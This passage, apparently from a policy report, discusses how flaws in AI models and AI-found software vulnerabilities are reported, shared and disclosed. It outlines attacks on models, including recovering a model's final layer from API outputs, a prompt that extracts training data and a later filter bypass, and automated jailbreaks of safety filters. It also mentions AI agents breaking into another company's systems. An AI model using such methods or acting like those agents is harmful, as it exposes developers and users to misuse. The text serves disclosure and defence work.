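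The form also has space for optional measurements of how often the flaw occurs. Making them optional keeps casual users from giving up, and it seems reasonable for someone who has seen a disturbing answer once. But a report of a jailbreak or prompt injection is much less useful without a success rate.

### A sample report, step by step

Longpre and colleagues give a sample report about an attack that steals part of a language model. A model's final layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token that could come next. OpenAI's API showed users some of the resulting probabilities and let them raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could reconstruct the full lists of scores by combining the results of many queries.

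Each list has tens of thousands of scores, but the final layer calculates all of them from the much shorter internal list, so the score lists contain a limited number of independent patterns. An attacker who collects enough lists can count these patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical method, to find the length of the internal list. The attack found lengths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage. It also recovered the final layer's weights almost exactly.

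The report would go through FLARE-AI as follows:

1. The researcher says that the flaw has already caused harm, that someone could use it maliciously and that it doesn't involve child sexual abuse material. The site uses her first two answers to choose the remaining questions.
2. She names OpenAI's products as the affected system and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the version.
3. She describes the attack, rates its severity as high and its prevalence as uncommon, and lists developers and organisations as the affected groups.
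4. She explains how to reproduce it and says that she plans to publish within 30 days.
5. The site turns her answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list that the site suggests.
6. Because this is a security flaw, the suggestions would include CERT/CC as well as OpenAI. CERT/CC would receive the report in VINCE, its existing platform for handling vulnerabilities.
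7. Staff at CERT/CC and its sister team for AI security incidents would review the report. If they thought it warranted action, they would arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says they can also issue a CVE number and a public notice.

The human review matters because a standard form doesn't make the answers accurate. The sample names GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected version, but its measurements come from ada and babbage. It also lists harm as having occurred, although the researcher found the flaw through testing and mentions no victim. That answer could send the report to databases of real incidents, where it would be misleading. The sample's publication date may also conflict with CERT/CC's policy, which normally allows 45 days before disclosure.

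Automatic routing has a more basic limit. The site chooses developers based on the systems the researcher names, and this researcher names only OpenAI's, so another company with similar features might never hear about the attack. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI security incident team and advised the project, points out that a person who spots a problem in one system usually isn't checking all the others. Somebody still has to check them, and CERT/CC is better placed to do so than most researchers.

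### CERT/CC's experience with jailbreaks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handled jailbreaks before FLARE-AI existed. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) covered a jailbreak of a single OpenAI model. Three months later, its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two jailbreaks, one of which affected eight services from different companies.

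CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, which offered the Grok chatbot, on 8 April. It published the notice on 25 April. Most of the companies had 50 days to respond, but X had only 17. When a coordinator discovers another affected company late, it must either give that company less time or delay publication.

DeepSeek is the only one of the seven companies with a statement in the notice. It replied that this was a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from the other six, yet it also wrote in the notice that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Some companies may have replied privately, but a reader can't tell which of them fixed their models. CERT/CC can contact companies and publish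 a notice, but it has no power to make them explain what they did.

### What worked when FLARE-AI opened

FLARE-AI opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. People could fill in the form, download a report and get a list of suggested recipients. But the site could send reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and Zhu and colleagues were still building the other connections. The paper describes a fuller system that could reach dozens of developers and agencies.

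Carnegie Mellon's announcement lists CERT/CC's VINCE platform among the routes that the FLARE-AI site connects to, so at least that link is more than a proposal. The announcement also suggests that FLARE-AI could help supply the AI cybersecurity clearing house that federal initiatives have called for. However, FLARE-AI doesn't prepare the incident reports that regulators require.

It is too early to judge whether the site leads to faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave that question, and whether the site changes the number of reports, to later research. They also warn that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason the site doesn't store reports centrally. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the site's results harder to measure because the recipients will hold much of the evidence.

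If the reporting system succeeds, it could receive too many reports. Security researchers told the team that small variations on the same prompt could flood it with near-duplicates. A form that sends each one to ten organisations would leave all ten sorting the same reports, unless a coordinator removes the duplicates first.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also warn each other directly. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that later published a jailbreak rating framework, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

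- Vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats to the models, including information about who may be trying to break into or manipulate them and by what methods.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously in dangerous ways.

Besides reporting bugs, a developer can warn its rivals about a group of attackers before finding any flaw, or tell them that a new model has an ability they should start testing for.

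The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared information such as vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

The update has no figures for how many flaws members shared, how many companies took part or how quickly they fixed the flaws, so one active member could have supplied nearly all the material. The Forum says the exchange helped members improve their security, which may well be true, but it gives no example that an outsider could check.

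The Forum says its legal arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, which limits cooperation among competitors. It doesn't explain in the update what a member may do with a rival's information or what happens if someone leaks it.

The FLARE-AI audit found little evidence of sharing between competitors, but the Forum's claims could also be right, because outsiders wouldn't see a confidential exchange. Even so, an independent researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member can't know whether the others will hear about it.

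### The SAFE draft

A different group of companies wants to share what it learns when AI agents misbehave. The Open Secure AI Alliance, formed by technology companies and other organisations in late July 2026, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the contributors. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier.

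According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), participants would use a confidential channel to report security incidents involving AI, misbehaviour by agents, and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, notify those affected, look for patterns across incidents, and publish recommendations.

Participating companies would have duties as well as access to warnings. They would have to report certain events and keep detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft also sets deadlines, including 72 hours for notifying customers.

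A short deadline helps only if companies notice incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident with a misconfigured test went unnoticed for roughly three months, so a 72-hour limit that began on discovery would have made little difference. The duty to keep records may be more useful, because investigators can use them to reconstruct what an agent did even if nobody was watching at the time.

It makes sense for the proposal to cover near misses. If an agent tries to enter another company's system and a firewall stops it, no victim will complain, and the developer may be the only one who knows. If the developer reports the attempt, others could learn from it before anyone is harmed. But companies have little reason to volunteer embarrassing incidents unless they trust the reporting channel. The proposal was still a request for comments in August 2026.

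The four channels differ mainly in who can use them and what the public learns:

| Channel | Who can submit | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone | The affected vendors | Notices and CVE numbers |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Recipients the reporter chooses | Whatever the recipients publish |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | Occasional summaries |
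| SAFE, as drafted | Participants, including independent researchers | The alliance, which notifies affected parties | Recommendations |

### Reasons for and against sharing

Developers have practical reasons to share what they learn about flaws. If attackers can get the same help from several models, one developer's fix does little to stop them, because they can switch to another model. The fix protects the public much better when the other developers make it too. Attackers already exchange jailbreaks on social media, so developers who keep their findings to themselves may know less than the attackers do.

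Antitrust law is a reason to set careful limits on sharing, but not a strong reason to withhold jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets past a filter reveals very little about a company's prices or plans. A warning about a capability of concern is riskier, since it may reveal what a rival's unreleased model can do. An agreement among competitors to delay their products would be riskier still, even if their motive was safety.

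Liability could discourage companies from receiving reports as well as sending them. Once a developer has a written warning about a jailbreak, it can no longer claim ignorance if someone uses that jailbreak to cause harm, and the warning might help a victim's lawyers. The company can respond by fixing the flaw promptly, but it may still be liable if only a partial fix is available. Legal protection for companies that share reports promptly would help, provided that it didn't excuse them from fixing the flaws.

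Rivalry between developers is harder to address with legal drafting. Longpre and colleagues suggest that competitive incentives stop developers from passing on reports of flaws. A company may fear that its rival will leak an embarrassing flaw, or may see no reason to use its engineers' time on a competitor's problem. A neutral coordinator can reduce both concerns by removing the names of the finder and the first developer from the report and notifying the other developers itself.

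The strongest objection to sharing a prompt with several developers is that each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A coordinator could reduce this risk by first testing the prompt on public models, then sending it in full only to the developers whose models fail and giving the others a general description. This would take time and require a safe harbour from each developer, but far fewer people would see the dangerous details.

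The Forum's small membership makes leaks less likely, but excludes many people who could use its information. Its planned trial with non-members will begin with other frontier companies. A small firm that runs a downloadable model on its own computers may need the warnings more than those companies do, because no large developer will update its copy. Academics are also excluded, so a researcher could spend months rediscovering a jailbreak that the Forum's members have known about for a year, or miss the chance to develop a defence because she doesn't know which attacks to study.

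SAFE's draft is much more open, with places for independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. The alliance has more than 120 organisations, so sending every detail to all of them would be reckless. Sending full reports only to analysts and affected parties, and lessons to everyone else, is a better compromise than excluding small organisations altogether.

### Figures that would show whether sharing works

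Each of these channels could show that it is useful without publishing attack prompts. It could report once a year how many flaws it received, how many affected more than one developer, and how many of the notified companies confirmed and repaired the flaw. It could also report the time between when the first and last developers were warned, which measures the delay that sharing is supposed to remove. The Whisper Leak team reported how many providers it notified and which ones had put defences in place, so even a small group can produce some of these figures.

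Repair counts alone could be misleading, since a company may block one prompt while close variants still work. A better test would measure whether attacks stop working. For example, if the Forum's members shared 50 jailbreaks in a year, an independent tester could try each one and several variants on every member's model on the day it was shared and again 30 days later. If the average success rate fell from 60% to 10%, the members' models would have become much harder to attack.

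That alone wouldn't show that sharing was the cause, because the members might have found and fixed the same flaws without help. The tester would need a comparison group of similar jailbreaks that the finder had reported to only one member. If the success rate of those jailbreaks against the other members' models fell from 60% to 50%, sharing would probably account for most of the larger improvement. Withholding a dangerous jailbreak for this comparison would be unethical, but the Forum could use less serious ones or study past cases in which a warning arrived late.

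The annual figures should also include the number of shared attacks that leaked before the affected companies repaired their models. A channel that speeds up many repairs might be worth an occasional leak of a minor jailbreak, but a single leaked attack involving biological weapons could outweigh the benefit of all those repairs.

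## Reporting software flaws that AI systems find

AI developers used to deal mainly with reports of flaws in their own products. Now that their models have become good at finding bugs, developers also have to decide whom to tell about flaws in other people's software, how quickly and in what form. When OpenAI announced rules for this in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), its systems had already found zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers.

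### OpenAI's outbound policy

OpenAI published its policy for reporting flaws in third-party software in June 2025. The September version, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), covers open-source and commercial software. It applies whether an AI agent found the flaw, an engineer found it by reading the code, or staff came across it while using the software at work.

If an OpenAI agent finds a memory error in a free image library, OpenAI's staff first confirm that the error matters for security. They then write a report with the likely damage, the affected versions and, where possible, a demonstration that the library's maintainers can run. A security engineer reviews the report before it goes out, because a model can write a convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist, which would waste the maintainers' time.

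OpenAI sends the report privately, usually to a security email address or through a private channel on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. It generally doesn't take part in bug bounties. It also checks whether its own systems use the library, so it can protect itself before most other users know about the flaw.

OpenAI sets no deadline for publishing a flaw and usually waits for the vendor's consent. It can publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, if the vendor doesn't respond or seems unlikely to fix it, if the law requires publication, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. It can also report the flaw to CISA or a similar body instead of the vendor.

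OpenAI expects its models to find more complex bugs, which may take longer to fix, and gives this as a reason for leaving the timing of publication open. But its grounds for publication are so broad that a vendor can hardly predict when OpenAI will use them. A vendor that replies but does little might also delay publication for a long time.

### Anthropic's deadlines and Google's early notices

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* does set deadlines, and they will become much shorter in 2027:

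| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | None | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others | 90 days |
| Extra time | Not needed | 14 days if the vendor is making progress | Up to 14 days if a patch is about to ship |
| Flaws already under attack | Can publish without consent | 7 days from 2027, with a possible 7 more | 7 days |
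| Full details after a patch | No fixed date | Generally 30 days later | 30 days later |
| What the public sees during the embargo | Usually nothing | A coded record, without the product's name | The vendor, the report date and the deadline |

Anthropic tests closed-source software only with permission. It labels reports that began with an AI finding, includes a suggested patch where it can, and tries to agree with a project on a pace before sending it many reports. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

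Anthropic is stricter with other people's software than with its own, since its bug bounty sets no deadline for Anthropic's repairs. It may not always enforce the deadlines it sets for others. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, noted that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without Anthropic disclosing them, and that another 168 would reach it within a month.

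Project Zero names the vendor before the bug is fixed, so customers know to expect a patch and the vendor knows they are waiting. Attackers learn very little from the name when the vendor is as large as Apple. For a small library with a few thousand lines of code, the name alone could be a useful hint, especially to someone who can have an AI model search all of it.

Anthropic withholds the software's name but publishes a hash of each finding, which is a string of characters calculated from a file that describes the flaw. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, and changing a single letter of the file would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the description hasn't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but the hash doesn't warn the software's users.

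### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing*, which offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model had also found a flaw in a line of FFmpeg code that automated tests had run five million times.

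The outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share information with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

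Partners initially had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. Critics argued that this left smaller organisations in danger. In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

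Anthropic changed the terms that month. Partners may now disclose their participation and share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, maintainers or the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure practices. Anthropic apparently began sending out the new terms the week before Gottheimer's letter, so the letter alone can't explain the change. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that financial regulators had been privately pressing for something similar.

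The new terms are a clear improvement, but they permit warnings without requiring them. A bank that finds a flaw in software its competitors also use can still decide to tell only the vendor. Some banks did more, passing findings on to community and regional banks that had no access to Mythos.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that other organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was also vetting the people who could use its models for cyber defence.

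On 6 October, Anthropic replaced this invitation system with applications for three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
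| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Glasswing members move to the Specialized level. Anthropic reviews each new application for that level with the US government. Independent researchers can now get access with a passport or other official ID, but only at the Defense level. They can use the models to check that a vulnerability is real, but not for general exploit development. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

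### More findings than patches

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast about 66,000 new CVE entries in 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. NIST already had a backlog of more than 27,000 entries waiting for details such as severity scores.

Many of the flaws that AI systems find have no CVE number yet. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for its own searches of open-source software, which stood as follows on 2 November:

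| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but the rate for all candidates may differ because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings. The confirmed total also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly from Anthropic, without the firms' check.

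Only 12% of the reported flaws have a patch. Many reports are recent, so this figure alone makes maintainers look slower than they are. However, Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic posts a disclosure dashboard for Claude Mythos security findings* (2026) recorded 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if every patch since then had fixed one of those flaws, only 39% of them would have had a patch after more than five months. That maximum may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals. Vendors fix nearly all the bugs that Project Zero reports on time, but many of those vendors have large paid security teams.

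Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. For each report, they have to reproduce the bug, decide whether an attacker could reach it, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Anthropic's searches have led to a dozen published CVE entries for FreeRDP, an open-source program for using a computer remotely. If each took one working day to handle, a maintainer with one free day a week would need almost three months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers are receiving more security reports, and Anthropic takes their existing workload into account when contacting them.

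Money could help, depending on what it pays for. Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source organisations. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported a further $35 million fund for open-source developers, made up of credits for using Claude. Developers can use the credits to draft patches, but volunteers still have to find time to check them.

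Patching can be much faster. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests fixes, had helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Its customers were probably scanning mostly their own code, so whoever learned about a flaw could also fix it.

### The American clearing house

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which also set up the voluntary model tests, tried to organise this flood of reports. Section 2(d) in the Federal Register told the Treasury secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. The clearing house has three tasks:

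- It coordinates scanning for vulnerabilities, so that several organisations don't search the same code without knowing about each other.
- It finds vulnerabilities and checks that they are real.
- It decides which repairs are most urgent and coordinates the distribution of patches.

The White House (2026) launched the clearing house in July under the name Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them. The administration had not yet explained how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day.

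CISA's August description was much more modest. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a software system that takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements become cases in VINCE, the platform CERT/CC also uses. For example, if OpenAI and Anthropic found the same flaw in FreeRDP, Gold Eagle could combine their reports so the maintainers had to read only one.

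That would save some work, but somebody still has to write the patch. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, security specialist Krell points out that coordination doesn't create engineers, and that federal agencies already miss mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The executive order also directs officials to look for grant money for projects that detect vulnerabilities, but paying maintainers to repair them would address the larger shortage.

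Companies also need to trust Gold Eagle with their unfixed flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, advises them to check whether a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information would protect them from liability. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The NSA's role may also discourage companies from sharing, because the agency spies on foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones. The order has no rule against using a reported flaw for spying before the vendor has fixed it. Such a rule would make companies more willing to share.

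### Whether a 90-day embargo still makes sense

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Independent discovery was common even before AI tools, and it appears to be becoming more likely. In November, Anthropic discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated each other, so similar models searching the same code find the same flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In Anthropic's tests, weaker public models also matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, though these were minor.

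The faster attackers can find a flaw, the more users gain from a short embargo and an early patch. As an invented example, suppose attackers have a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in any month, which gives them about a 6% chance over a three-month embargo. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to 49%. Shortening the embargo to one month would reduce it to 20%.

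But they gain only if the patch is ready. If it isn't, publishing after 30 days reveals the flaw to every attacker, including those who would never have found it. Anthropic's figures suggest that this could happen often with open-source projects. According to *Policy Pulse*, the Cloud Security Alliance similarly argues that organisations still need roughly 90 days to patch, even though AI has made discovery far faster. It proposes a standard machine-readable format and faster handling of reports that include a working exploit.

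Using the same embargo for every flaw therefore makes less sense than it did. Anthropic's 2027 deadlines vary with severity, which is reasonable, but a flaw's severity doesn't show how easily someone else could find it. A finder could test this by running several public models on the same code. If they find the flaw, attackers probably can too, and the vendor should get a short deadline and help with the patch. If only a restricted model finds it, 90 days may still be safe. The test wouldn't be conclusive, since an attacker might use better prompts or spend more on computing, but it would help maintainers decide which flaws to fix first.

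Even a well-chosen deadline doesn't help with flaws that haven't been reported yet, because the embargo starts only when the maintainer gets the report. Anthropic holds back some confirmed findings because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them, and it slows its reporting when a project is overloaded. A flaw can therefore wait for months with no deadline while attackers search the same code.

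## Publishing or withholding attack research

An embargo on a software flaw is supposed to end with a patch. A researcher who has found a way to attack an AI model can't count on one, so she has to decide how much of her work to publish as well as when. She has roughly five choices:

| Choice | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Users and defenders get the warning immediately | Attackers can use the method before any repair |
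| Publish everything after a fix | Others can check the work, and fewer users are exposed | The fix may be late or partial |
| Publish the result without the method | The public learns that the weakness exists | Other researchers can't check it, and experts may guess the rest |
| Share it privately | The people who can repair the flaw get full details | Nobody else can tell whether they act |
| Stay silent | Attackers learn nothing from her | The flaw stays open for the next person who finds it |

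She can also combine these, for instance by giving developers the whole method and the public only the result.

### The argument for openness, premise by premise

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when publication helps defenders more than attackers. They were responding to a dispute that began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Their subject was the misuse of AI research rather than flaws in AI systems, but most of their questions apply to a jailbreak too. The case for publishing one depends on five premises:

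1. **Attackers would get the method anyway.** They might discover it themselves or learn it from each other. If so, publication gives them little.
2. **The remaining attackers couldn't use the paper.** A state laboratory may not need it and a beginner may not understand it. The people who gain most are in between, skilled enough to apply the method but not to invent it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing code widens it, because applying the method then takes less skill.
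3. **Defenders learn something new.** A warning is worth little if the developer already knows about the flaw.
4. **Defenders can do something about it.** Some weaknesses are too basic to remove without rebuilding the system.
5. **The repair reaches the systems in use.** A fix that millions of people have to install themselves will protect only some of them.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone in a field could use it to excuse publishing something that the field as a whole should withhold. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they want everyone to make. That question is a good way to set a norm, but it is less helpful to a researcher who knows that another team will publish the same result next week, because withholding her paper would protect almost nobody.

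### Whether the software norm carries over

The argument for publishing flaws usually holds for software. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Outsiders also find software flaws fairly easily, so keeping a flaw secret doesn't delay attackers for long.

Flaws in locks are harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that AI research resembles locks more than software does, so publishing it would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody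 can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

That reason is weak for a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the developer can change a filter for every user overnight. Hosted models do even better than ordinary software on the fifth premise, while downloadable models do much worse because nobody can recall the copies. The fourth premise is difficult for both kinds of model, because repairs are often partial.

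Publishing an attack can help even when the developer has no fix, because users can also defend themselves. A hospital that learns that chatbots can leak their training data, for example, can keep patient records out of training. CSET expected responsibility for AI security to move from vendors towards users, much as it did for people who kept running Windows XP after Microsoft stopped supporting it.

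### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) described an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and reproduce text it had memorised. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data. An earlier paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), had done this on a smaller scale with GPT-2 and argued that publicising the attack would do more good than harm. But GPT-2 was freely available and trained on public web pages, while ChatGPT was a commercial product.

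According to the team's web post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one member noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper, and the team understood what it had found on 31 July. It sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November. It also sent drafts to the developers of the downloadable models in the study. The team withheld very little and even printed the prompt.

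By then OpenAI had added a defence. ChatGPT refused the prompt when reporters at 404 Media tried it, although a test by The Decoder suggested that a copy of the model on Microsoft's cloud was still vulnerable. The model had memorised its training data and could be made to reveal it, and the team warned that fixing this weakness is much harder than blocking a prompt.

Two security engineers at Dropbox soon showed that the warning was justified. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) reported that a variation on the prompt got past OpenAI's filter and extracted training data from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told OpenAI on 24 January 2024 and saw that it had blocked the attack by 29 January. OpenAI had asked them to wait 90 days before publishing, but let them publish after 55 days, on 19 March.

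This case supports both sides. The gap was open for two months after the first paper appeared, and any attacker who read the paper could have looked for it. But the people known to have found it were defenders, and they got it closed within a week of reporting it. The first premise also holds up fairly well, since several people had independently found the strange behaviour by early August 2023 and at least one had posted about it, though they didn't realise the output was training data.

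### Part of a production model, 2024

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of OpenAI models through ordinary queries. FLARE-AI's designers later used this attack for their sample report. According to the team's web summary of the same name (2024), the researchers thought of the method in 2020 but saw a practical use for it only in October 2023. They built a working version in November, and in December they warned every service they knew to be vulnerable and several others that might be open to a variant. Google changed its service after the 90-day embargo, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team then published the method.

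The fix limited the use of two features together, which made the attack much more expensive but still possible. Some other companies, including Anthropic, weren't vulnerable because they had never offered one of the features.

The researchers were more cautious about releasing their results than their method. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything and deleted the data afterwards. They published the internal sizes of older models that OpenAI had retired, but withheld the size of GPT-3.5 at OpenAI's request. They also chose not to extract GPT-3.5's final layer, and estimated that doing so would cost up to $8,000.

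Carlini and colleagues argued that the flaw existed whether or not they reported it, and that attackers would probably find something so simple. Another research group had discovered it at about the same time. The software norm worked well here because the flaw was largely in the design of the service, which the companies could change without retraining their models.

### A jailbreak without a complete fix, 2026

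On 17 February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated way to find universal jailbreaks. The method had worked against the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to stop biological misuse. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that the institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it with the institute's help and were working on defences when the paper appeared.

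When UK AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, it withheld its code, the working jailbreaks and some details of the method. To test whether it had withheld enough, it watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public paper, and found that they would have needed substantial further research. According to the paper, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with assistance.

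The paper gave three reasons for publishing. The attack exploits a general property of filters, so defenders elsewhere need to know about it. Sophisticated attackers are probably exploring similar ideas already. And the results point to a better defence, looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately.

The second and third reasons match the first and fourth premises. The first reason supports both publishing and withholding, since a weakness that nobody can patch stays useful to attackers for as long as the warning stays useful to defenders. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) found that the attack still got past Anthropic's latest deployed filter 92–100% of the time on three Claude models. That test covered only the filter, not the account bans that such an attack would normally trigger. Still, a researcher who waited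 for a complete fix might never have published.

At least one organisation has also made withholding the method a written policy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks, keeps its prompts, templates and code secret. Developers learn the general reason for a failure, while authorised auditors can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions. The secrecy also keeps developers from training their models specifically to pass the test.

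In 2023 and 2024, researchers withheld the whole method for 90 days and then released it, whereas in the 2026 cases they are withholding part of it indefinitely. The danger has also changed, from leaked text to assistance with biological weapons, which may explain the difference better than the date does. The joint 2025 poisoning study, which tested mostly harmless effects, openly reported how few documents an attacker needs.

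### Company review and conference rules

Researchers at AI companies generally need their employer's approval to publish, and the companies reveal little about how they decide. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its internal vetting stricter and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act against a rival. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company doesn't block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them once the affected companies have had a chance to fix the flaws.

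The two historical cases partly support that reply, because Google DeepMind staff led both. Nine of the fourteen people who wrote the 2024 paper worked there, and the attack affected Google's own PaLM-2 model. But the paper gives measurements only for OpenAI's commercial models, the only ones for which the team could get advance permission. Carlini and colleagues don't explain why they had no permission for Google's models.

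Academic conferences add a second check. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main security conferences, has told authors in recent years that warning vendors of a flaw 45 to 90 days before publication meets their ethical obligations. Authors can submit a paper before warning the vendor, but the paper must describe what they have done or plan to do about the flaw. The International Conference on Machine Learning, which accepted the 2024 paper, has required a statement about a paper's wider impact, though a stock sentence is enough if the work raises no unusual concerns.

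Conference rules make researchers explain their decisions, but they apply too late to control a release, because most researchers in the field put their papers online before a conference publishes them. The 2024 team did so as soon as its embargo ended. A company can veto a paper before it goes online, but outsiders can't see when this happens.

### Telling public protection from reputation protection

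Secrecy that protects the public keeps attackers from repeating an attack. Secrecy that protects a reputation keeps customers, regulators and rivals from learning that the attack worked. A company can sincerely give the first reason while benefiting from the second, so its stated motives are poor evidence. What it does is easier to check:

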